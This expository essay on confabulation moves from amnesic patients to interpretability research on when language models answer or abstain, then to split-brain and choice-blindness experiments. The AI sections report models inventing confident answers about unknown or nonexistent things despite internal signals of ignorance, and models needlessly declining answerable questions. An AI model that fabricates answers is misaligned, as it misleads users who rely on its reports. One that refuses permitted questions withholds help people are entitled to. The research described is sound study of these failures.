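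The riskiest prediction is that a patient who has completely lost the hippocampus on both sides should have severe amnesia but never confabulate, because temporal consciousness is supposed to depend on it. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus, and 28 other cases in which it was also intact. Schnider disagrees, and says that patients can confabulate even when damage to the hippocampus is as severe as possible. The young lawyer is one of the disputed cases. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, her inflammation was pronounced in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right, so she may have had enough working hippocampus to confabulate.

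### The orbitofrontal filter

Schnider asked why some patients lose track of what is real now, whereas most theorists ask why patients give false answers. He argues that before a person is aware of the content of a memory or thought, the brain normally checks whether it concerns the present. If it doesn't, the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex sends a signal that marks it as irrelevant to what is going on. When damage prevents this signal, the person experiences every thought as being about the present. The retired psychiatrist's memories of her working life were largely genuine, but no signal marked them as out of date.

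His group tests the filter with a series of pictures, some of them repeated. In the first round, participants say whether they have already seen each picture. This is fairly easy, because only the repeated pictures look familiar. In the second round, they see the same set of pictures and must say "yes" only if a picture has already appeared *in that round*. Now every picture looks familiar, so participants have to tell whether they saw it in this round or only in the previous one. Someone who takes a pill every morning has a similar problem when they remember taking one but may not be sure whether it was today.

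Healthy people find the second round almost as easy as the first. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate do no worse in it than in the first. But patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation wrongly say "yes" much more often in the second round, even after a break of half an hour or more. The more of these errors patients made, the more confused they were about the date, the place and their situation. When a patient's performance on the test recovered, the patient also stopped confabulating and became oriented again.

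Schnider overlaid the lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months and found the greatest overlap in the rear inner orbitofrontal cortex. The same area was active when healthy people did repeated rounds of the task. Electrical recordings showed that within 200 to 300 milliseconds, their brains responded differently to pictures that were new to the second round. Signs of learning and recognition appeared only at around 400 to 600 milliseconds.

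Schnider thinks the filter grew out of a much older ability, which psychologists call extinction. An animal that has learned to expect food from a certain choice will normally stop making that choice once the food stops coming. Monkeys with damage to this part of the orbitofrontal cortex have trouble stopping, and some cells there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. The psychiatrist similarly kept looking for her patients even though she never found them.

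To test this idea, his group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more difficulty switching when the target moved to the other face. Across all the patients, difficulty switching correlated strongly with disorientation, but other cognitive measures did not. A drug experiment adds some support. On a very hard version of the picture task, healthy people gave more false "yes" answers after taking L-DOPA, which the body turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

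Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that the brain could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Their objection would be serious if the filter had to establish whether the dinner took place, but on Schnider's account it only has to register that the memory doesn't belong to the present. They also point out that his tests cover minutes, while patients confuse events that are years apart. That gap is real, but patients' scores are linked to their recovery, which makes it less likely that the tests measure something unrelated to their confusion.

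A faulty filter explains only some confabulations. Schnider reports that relatively few patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter, and that wrong answers in memory tests are unrelated to this fault. The picture task may also predict reality confusion poorly when researchers choose patients by disease instead of matching them for the severity of their amnesia.

Most people with damage in the relevant area don't confuse reality for long, and Schnider doesn't know why some do. He also doesn't know how nearly all of those patients eventually recover, sometimes only after many months. Dalla Barba and colleagues note that in a follow-up by Schnider's group, seven of eight patients stopped confabulating. The 13 patients in their own study hardly changed in a year. That may be because they had already been ill for 16 months on average when the study began, so people who recover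 within weeks had little chance of being in it.

Those 13 patients also had varied brain damage. Three had no visible lesion on a brain scan, and others had damage towards the back of the brain. Schnider attributes confabulation to the orbitofrontal cortex only in patients who act on their confabulations, and even then he excludes dementia and general confusion. The varied damage would contradict a broader theory that every confabulation comes from that area.

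### Poor memory is not enough

Amnesia alone doesn't make people confabulate, and frontal damage alone doesn't always do so. Kopelman compared C with two patients who did not confabulate. One had damage to both temporal lobes but not the frontal lobes, and the other had large areas of dead tissue in both frontal lobes but no temporal damage. Another of his patients, a 47-year-old secretary with Korsakoff's syndrome, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within a month. Two months later her memory was still very poor. She scored below 50 on a memory scale, although her IQ was 115.

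Knowing that one's memory is poor doesn't prevent confabulation either. The second patient whom Belli and colleagues describe, a man in his late fifties, was well aware that his memory was failing, but he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. She was probably just moving things while she looked after it. The woman who described imaginary trips was unaware of her memory problems, but she confabulated less as time went on.

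The man answered all 165 questions in the battery correctly, which is surprising because he scored zero on several tests of delayed recall. His case is also hard to classify because his belief that his sister was a thief could be a delusion. Belli and colleagues favour confabulation because he seemed worried rather than angry and his claims had some basis in reality.

These patients can recognise some gaps in their knowledge, as their answers about 1985 show. They go wrong when a false memory comes to mind and feels like a true one. The students who named Sydney as the capital of Australia had healthy brains and made a similar mistake, but they could have corrected it by looking at a map. C still believed that his brother had emigrated, even though his brother visited him every week.

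One of Schnider's patients was so wary of the second round of the picture task that he said "no" to every picture. This kept him from claiming to recognise pictures he hadn't yet seen in that round. When the researchers told him that they would also count the repeated pictures he recognised correctly, he began saying "yes" again and made the same errors as the other patients who confused reality.

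## How a language model comes to answer when it should abstain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found evidence that the model declines to answer by default, and that a familiar name can switch this default off.

The researchers built a substitute for Haiku that is easier to interpret and used it to look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular athlete or a statement that information is missing. They then strengthened or weakened the features in Haiku itself to see whether its answers changed.

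When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting them as a user's question, it continued with "Pickleball", much as a model will supply a date after "Adam Kalai was born on". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Sport features still pushed it towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Almost any chat message activates the "can't answer" features, and unfamiliar names activate them further.

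The same question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

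Other interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

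### A familiar name without the fact

This arrangement can fail when a model has seen a name often but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, Haiku declined to answer.

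The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Haiku declined the question about Karpathy too. Recognising his name was apparently enough to weaken the default refusal, although Haiku couldn't name one of his papers. His connection with deep learning then made a famous deep-learning paper a plausible guess.

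Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two families of open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that responded to only one of these groups. The best ones separated known names from unknown ones in all four categories. One responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while another responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

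The smallest Gemma 2 model declined only some of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening its unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

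The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. The model had evidently learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, before anyone trained it to decline to answer. The later training probably linked this distinction to phrases such as "I don't have information about".

### Detecting a fake and answering anyway

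That link can be weak. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 similar questions about real ones. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated the two groups perfectly. But the model made up answers to about 70% of a set of 100 questions about invented things.

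At each step, the model's internal state is a list of 2,304 numbers, or a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Researchers can find a direction in this space that separates invented things from real ones, and push the model's state along it. Galeone and colleagues derived one direction from the model's activity. It separated the two groups perfectly, but pushing along it made the model make up more answers. Pushing along another direction, which they built from words that often begin a cautious reply, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

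They calculated that this second direction is about 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, from one that produces refusals. The exact angle means little, because it depends on which words the researchers chose. They treated "It" as a cautious opening when building one direction and a compliant opening when building the other. They found that the angle doesn't predict how easily one can change a model's behaviour.

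The perfect detection may also be less impressive than it sounds, because part of the signal could be that "Norlandia" is an unusual string of letters. The size of the numbers that represent a name, before the model has processed them, was enough to identify invented names 83% of the time. But one part of the model also distinguished obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly.

Ferrando's group got refusals from the same model by strengthening a feature, whereas Galeone's group amplified a feature by a factor of up to 50 without producing more refusals. The two groups used different features, so their results don't contradict each other, but a feature that detects ignorance well may have little influence on the answer.

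### The choice before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes anything. A model's probabilities for the next token come from scores that it gives to every possible token. The researchers collected 17 first words that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other word as the start of an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

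Δ = (highest score of an answering word) − (highest score of an abstaining word).

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The top answering word is e^Δ times as probable as the top abstaining word. On one unanswerable question, a model had a Δ of 3.25, which made the top answering word about 26 times as probable.

The first word of a reply doesn't always show whether the model will abstain. "I" is on the abstaining list because it begins "I don't know", but it also begins "I believe it was 1912". A reply can also start like an answer and end by admitting ignorance. Still, the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in their full replies 97.6% of the time, although the researchers classified those replies by searching for set phrases and could have missed unusual wording.

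The experiments tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions had no answer that the model could properly give. In KUQ, these were questions nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the accompanying passage didn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, the model had to combine several documents, and one was missing.

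AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.811, with scores from 0.640 to 0.913 depending on the model and dataset.

A high AUROC doesn't prevent wrong answers. Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 6, 4 and 1, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 3, −1 and −2. The answerable question has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. But the model still answers the unanswerable question with a margin of 3. If it required a margin above 3 before answering, it would decline the answerable question with a margin of 1.

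On average, the ten models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call it unsupported commitment when a model answers despite internal signals that it can't, and they see it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

The evidence only partly supports this description. In their results, the models also leaned towards declining about 29% of the *answerable* questions, so they weren't simply too eager to answer. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the lowest rate of unsupported commitment, would have declined 45% of the answerable questions. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the models had imperfect resolution, so they would make some errors of both kinds at any threshold.

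AUROC is also calculated over a whole set of questions, so it can't show that a signal was present for each question that a model wrongly answered. The 27% therefore probably includes some cases where the model failed to detect the problem and others where it detected the problem but answered anyway.

### Early pressure to answer and late correction

The researchers attached adjustable gates to around 80 candidate parts in each model to find which ones affect the margin. Some parts were attention heads, which move information between words, and others were layers that process the information at each word. A fully open gate leaves a part's output unchanged, and a closed gate removes it.

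The researchers first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued in two runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close them. They called a part commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Parts whose gates followed the pressure were irrelevant. The remaining parts, which they named the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up only 2% to 12% of each model.

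In all ten models, parts that promoted answering outnumbered those that promoted abstaining in the first 60% of the layers. The running total of contributions to the margin also favoured answering through about 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up declining. In those cases, the total then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to make the model abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that pressure to answer builds up early and that the later correction is often too weak.

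The names "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are misleading. The method sorts parts by whether they raise the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions. In one of the researchers' examples, a part adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards answering, but it counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate would help. By the same rule, a part that does nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting.

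This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts made the models answer more, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Nearly 32% of all decisions changed from declining to answering, and only about 3% changed the other way. The average AUROC also fell by 0.17. Many of these parts evidently help the model tell which questions it can answer. The rise and fall of the total margin is better evidence for late correction, because it doesn't depend on how the parts are labeled.

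Amplifying the parts of the models that promote abstention mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When the researchers tripled the output of these parts, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A person who requires more confidence before answering makes much the same trade, without getting better at telling which answers are right.

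### Reading the signal with a second program

If a model's activity contains information that its answers don't reflect, another program might be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network that took as input what each part of the circuit contributed to the margin and predicted the chance that the question was answerable. The model would abstain if that chance was too low.

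This policy led to the right choice on 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' published accuracy and recall scores, averaged over the ten models. They cover only the half of the questions kept for testing, so they differ slightly from the earlier figures.

| Why there was no answer | Unanswerable but answered: margin alone | Unanswerable but answered: with the policy | Answerable but declined: margin alone | Answerable but declined: with the policy |
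|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows it (KUQ) | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| The passage doesn't contain it (SQuAD 2.0) | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| A document is missing (MuSiQue) | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals. The policy prevented most of the wrong answers to questions that nobody can answer, but hardly any of those given when the passage lacked the answer. When a document was missing, the policy more than doubled the wrong answers.

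The large gain on KUQ may have come from the network learning to recognise types of question, since questions about unsolved problems and future events often look different from ordinary factual ones. The network did improve accuracy for every model on two datasets it hadn't seen in training, but by an average of only 6.9 percentage points.

The circuit seems to hold useful information, since a network that used the same number of randomly chosen other parts did no better than the margin alone. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses a broader range of the model's activity, reached about 79%, so information about answerability is not confined to the circuit.

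Both examples the researchers describe in detail also raise doubts about what they counted as hallucination. In one, a small Llama model said yes when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset classes the question as unanswerable, but a yes seems defensible.

In the other, a passage about a Scottish election reported that many of Labour's leading figures had lost their seats, and the question was whose leading figures had returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return. This corrects the question's false premise and is arguably more helpful than "I don't know". The circuit's parts pushed quite strongly towards abstaining, so the pressure to answer must have come from elsewhere in the model.

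The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have answers, such as what PGGB stands for or when Adam Kalai was born. It repeated the main steps on two models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but didn't test any large commercial chatbots.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided some of these problems in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking about things they had made up. Any description of such a thing must be an invention, so nobody needs to know the right answer to mark it. They recombined pieces of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers.

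When researchers asked six small open models what something nonexistent meant, the models invented content 33.4% of the time. They wrongly treated it as real only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Averaged across question types, Gemma 3 12B gave invented answers 73% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 7% of the time.

The gap between the two questions was larger in several models that the researchers tested on a smaller set of invented terms.

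| Model | Treated the term as real when asked if it exists | Invented a meaning when asked for one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |

Asking what a term means presupposes that the term exists, much as asking people whether they were for or against the Public Affairs Act presupposed that there was such an act. Asking whether the term exists works a little like the pollsters' filter, because it raises the possibility that there is nothing to explain. But it also lets the model answer "no", which isn't an admission of ignorance. A model that always said "no" would get a perfect score on this question without recognising anything.

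The gap also disappeared in one case, when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about made-up names of events, places and creative works. It gave false answers to about 29% of each kind of question.

Some of the models with the best scores did well partly because they abstained too often. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often when asked about invented things, but they also tended to decline more often than other models when asked about real, well-known things. Jung and Gonen also read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found that 11 included false information about something related.

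Users will more often ask about rare things than nonexistent ones. Across models and types of question, the rate of abstaining on invented things correlated strongly with the rate on rare real things (0.755) and much less with the rate on common ones (0.322). Web search often helps a chatbot identify nonexistent terms, because the search finds nothing. It may help less with rare real terms, because finding a few pages can lead the chatbot to give an answer they don't support.

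Models also differ in how they respond to questions about real but little-known people. In the 2026 study *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, some models often declined to describe such people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

A classifier that detects ignorance in a model's activity shows researchers that the information is there, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The experiments on Haiku and Gemma give stronger evidence of use, because changing certain features changed whether the models answered. Ferrando and colleagues caution that recognising which names it has facts about doesn't imply that a model has other kinds of self-knowledge.

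*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer doesn't draw on anything the model has learned about the subject, the model's internal activity follows a fairly consistent pattern, which makes it easier to train the model to decline. False answers that draw on real associations with the subject share no such pattern, and after training to refuse, models declined only about 28% to 33% of the questions that led to these errors.

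Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like this kind of error. Karpathy does work on deep learning, and the paper is famous in that field, so most of what went into the answer was true.

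## Explaining one's own behaviour without access to its causes

People usually expect to know why they did something. An explanation of one's own behaviour is faithful if it names the actual cause. A sincere speaker may name something else, and listeners rarely find out because they don't know the true cause either. Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful by supplying a cause themselves and then asking for an explanation.

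### A shovel for the chicken shed

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of a person's view and mainly controls the opposite hand. After the operation, researchers can show a picture to one hemisphere without the other receiving any information about it. Speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so a patient can talk only about what that side received.

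*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement. They showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel, which goes with snow, with his left. When the experimenter asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Nothing about snow had reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech, so the right answer would have been that he didn't know why he chose the shovel.

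Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, think it preserves the patient's feeling of being one person in control of one body. In one of their cases, a patient stood up after his right hemisphere received the command to stand, and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink. In *A little history goes a long way*, a patient given the same command said he needed to stretch.

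Split-brain patients don't always have an explanation for what they do, although Gazzaniga has written that the interpreter is driven to explain "regardless of circumstances". The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had reached only his right hemisphere, and whose comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. One of the first split-brain patients reported in 1940 that she would put on her dress with her right hand while her left hand pulled it off. She said that the muscles on her left side didn't coordinate well with the rest of her body, which was a fair description of the problem. Marinsek and Gazzaniga accept that the feeling of control breaks down when the hands conflict.

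The conversations also leave doubt about what the patients believed. An experimenter who asks "Why did you do that?" implies that there was a reason, and some replies sound like jokes. One patient drew a smiling face after the word "smile" had reached his right hemisphere and "face" his left. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?"

A patient who guesses can also be right. In one test that Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe, researchers asked a patient, P.S., how much he liked 16 words, and his two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of them. If he had explained his right hemisphere's ratings by the tastes he could talk about, he would often have been correct. He would have been wrong about the career it preferred, though. He routinely said he wanted to be a draftsman, but when researchers asked his right hemisphere, he spelled out "automobile race" with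 Scrabble tiles.

The shovel case is good evidence that someone can fluently explain an action without access to its cause. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because an intact corpus callosum would have carried the information about the snow to the speaking hemisphere. Split-brain patients may also differ from one another. *A little history goes a long way* calls it an unresolved question whether they all have two separate streams of consciousness, or whether earlier disease had reorganised some of their brains.

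### Identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people also explain their choices without access to the causes. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair.

When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the garments' position. According to Bortolotti, people named features such as softness or colour. The interviewer then asked whether position might have affected their choice, and almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices through the garments' smell. They suggest that shoppers tend to pass over the first things they see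 in case something better comes later.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third agreed that these had probably influenced them. But for some cues nobody reported an influence, and for another the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

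People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with others in their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and used private information only to check quickly that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

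If this is right, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's choices about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the application said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each of the five facts had influenced each rating. Another group never saw the application and guessed how such facts would influence their own judgement.

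The table gives correlations, in which 1 means perfect agreement about the relative influence of the five facts and 0 means no agreement.

| Quality the readers rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. For the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. An accurate report is not enough to show self-awareness, just as the Korsakoff's patient's correct answer that it was Tuesday was not enough to show knowledge of the day. Nisbett and Wilson therefore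 proposed a stricter test, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation.

Each correlation seems to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so the three low figures in the middle column are imprecise. The close match between readers and outsiders is more convincing because it appears for all four qualities.

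### Explaining or justifying?

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But they were poor at picking such situations, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect and many they expected to be useless affected people.

They also acknowledged that the influences they studied may have been only one cause among several. If 10% of students name Tide without a cue and 20% with one, about half of the students who named it after the cue would have done so anyway. A student who explained her answer by saying that her mother used Tide might have been entirely right. Similarly, the totals show a preference for the right-hand stockings, but nobody can tell which shoppers' choices the position changed.

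Another objection is that the shoppers were justifying their choices rather than reporting what caused them. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each say that they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia chooses her pair because it looks brightest to her, so her explanation is true even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chooses his pair because of its position and thinks of brightness only afterwards, so he confabulates. Swati also chooses by position, but she thinks the interviewer wants to know what is good about her choice, so she makes no claim about what caused it.

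Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the experiment but doesn't rule out Swati's or Sylvia's. The interviewer's second question, "Did its position affect you?", helps to separate the three because it can't be a request for a justification, as "Why did you choose that pair?" can. Swati should therefore have answered it differently. People who denied an effect either didn't know about it or, as Nisbett and Wilson concede, didn't want to look foolish. Sylvia could have denied it sincerely, because position might have changed how bright the stockings looked without her noticing.

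*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision, when its proper target is the decision process itself. On this view, the stocking study may not count against introspection, since shoppers could have been aware of comparing the pairs and settling on one. But that doesn't make their explanations faithful, because someone who asks "why?" often wants to know the cause.

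The interviewer also misled the shoppers by asking which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, just as pollsters misled people by asking about a law that didn't exist. But the misleading question can't be the whole explanation, because Nisbett and Wilson found a similar preference for the item on the right when 378 people chose among four different nightgowns.

### Defending a face one did not choose

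A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues made it easier to tell whether an explanation fits the choice. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they preferred it, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

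If someone says they chose a face for its smile, but only the rejected woman is smiling, the smile can't have caused the choice. The stockings experiment had no way to check explanations like this. Johansson's group also compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones and found no significant differences in content. They suggested that people may make up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. But the explanations could also be similar because people in both situations describe what they like about the picture in front of them.

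Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, got a similar result in Singapore with photographs on a computer screen. Their 32 participants noticed 16.9% of 160 swaps at the time. Seven of the 12 people who noticed a swap failed to report a later one. When participants rated all the faces later that day, they still preferred the ones they had originally chosen, but by less if the researchers had swapped them. This difference did not appear when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later.

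People are harder to fool about things that matter to them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) cites a study in which children chose between familiar chocolate brands and noticed about 85% of the times their choice was swapped. In another study, people who were shown altered versions of their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost all the changes.

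Political opinions fall somewhere in between. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), magicians posed as researchers in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 56 people had given to a questionnaire, then asked them to justify the results. People noticed a problem with 40% of the reversed answers they discussed, and assumed the mistake was their own. None of those who had named a candidate switched to the other, although their altered answers suggested they should.

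In a much larger online version, people were less confident in reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't ask to change the reversed answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the website always put a reversed answer just past the middle of the scale, so people may have been less confident partly because the substituted opinions were mild.

### Confident about the wrong choice

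Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure what information people had when they accepted a false account of their choice. Thirty participants watched an overlapping face and spiral on a screen and chose one to concentrate on. A computer estimated their choice from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The screen then showed a picture of what they had supposedly attended to, and they reported their real choice and their confidence in it. The picture matched the computer's estimate in three quarters of the trials and contradicted it in the rest. Participants knew that the picture could be deceptive.

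Participants' reports agreed with the computer's estimate 71% of the time after matching feedback and 57% of the time after contradictory feedback. In a smaller group who also did trials without feedback, matching feedback increased agreement compared with those trials, and contradictory feedback reduced it. Contradictory feedback also reversed the usual link between confidence and accuracy.

| Feedback | Agreement when participants were confident | Agreement when they were not |
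|---|---|---|
| Matched the estimate | 80% | 58% |
| Contradicted the estimate | 46% | 66% |

Participants followed the false feedback more often and more confidently when the brain signal for their choice was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about a choice with outside evidence and rely more on outside evidence when the internal evidence is poor. This could explain why people notice swaps of familiar chocolate more readily than swaps of strangers' faces. It also fits a study they cite, in which participants noticed many more swaps after the experimenter appeared incompetent.

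The computer's errors complicate this result. It was right only about 78% of the time in training, when the researchers told participants what to attend to. Even if participants always knew what they had attended to, they would confidently agree with the supposedly deceptive feedback whenever the computer was wrong, because the feedback would then be true. The researchers would record this agreement as a confident confabulation.

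These computer errors can't explain why the feedback changed people's reports. The researchers decided in advance which trials would be deceptive, so errors should have reduced agreement equally after both kinds of feedback. But they could explain some of the reversal in confidence. In practice trials, Rebouillat and colleagues found that the signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong, so errors are less likely to explain the link with weak signals. Participants also reported only what they had attended to and gave no reasons, so the study is more about mistaking one's choice than explaining it.

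### Noticing and saying nothing

In most of these experiments, researchers assumed that participants who did not mention a swap had not noticed it. Grassi and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and by asking them afterwards which choices had been swapped. They did one experiment with colour photographs of varied scenes and another with black-and-white faces like those in earlier studies. Each participant went through eight swaps on a computer.

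| | Photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, even when they said nothing. Before revealing the swaps in the photograph experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned that their selections had changed. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures.

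These eight people knew, or at least suspected, that they had chosen something else, and they did what the experimenter seemed to want, like the children who politely agreed that a jumper is angrier than a tree. They were therefore not confabulating in the sense Johansson's group had in mind.

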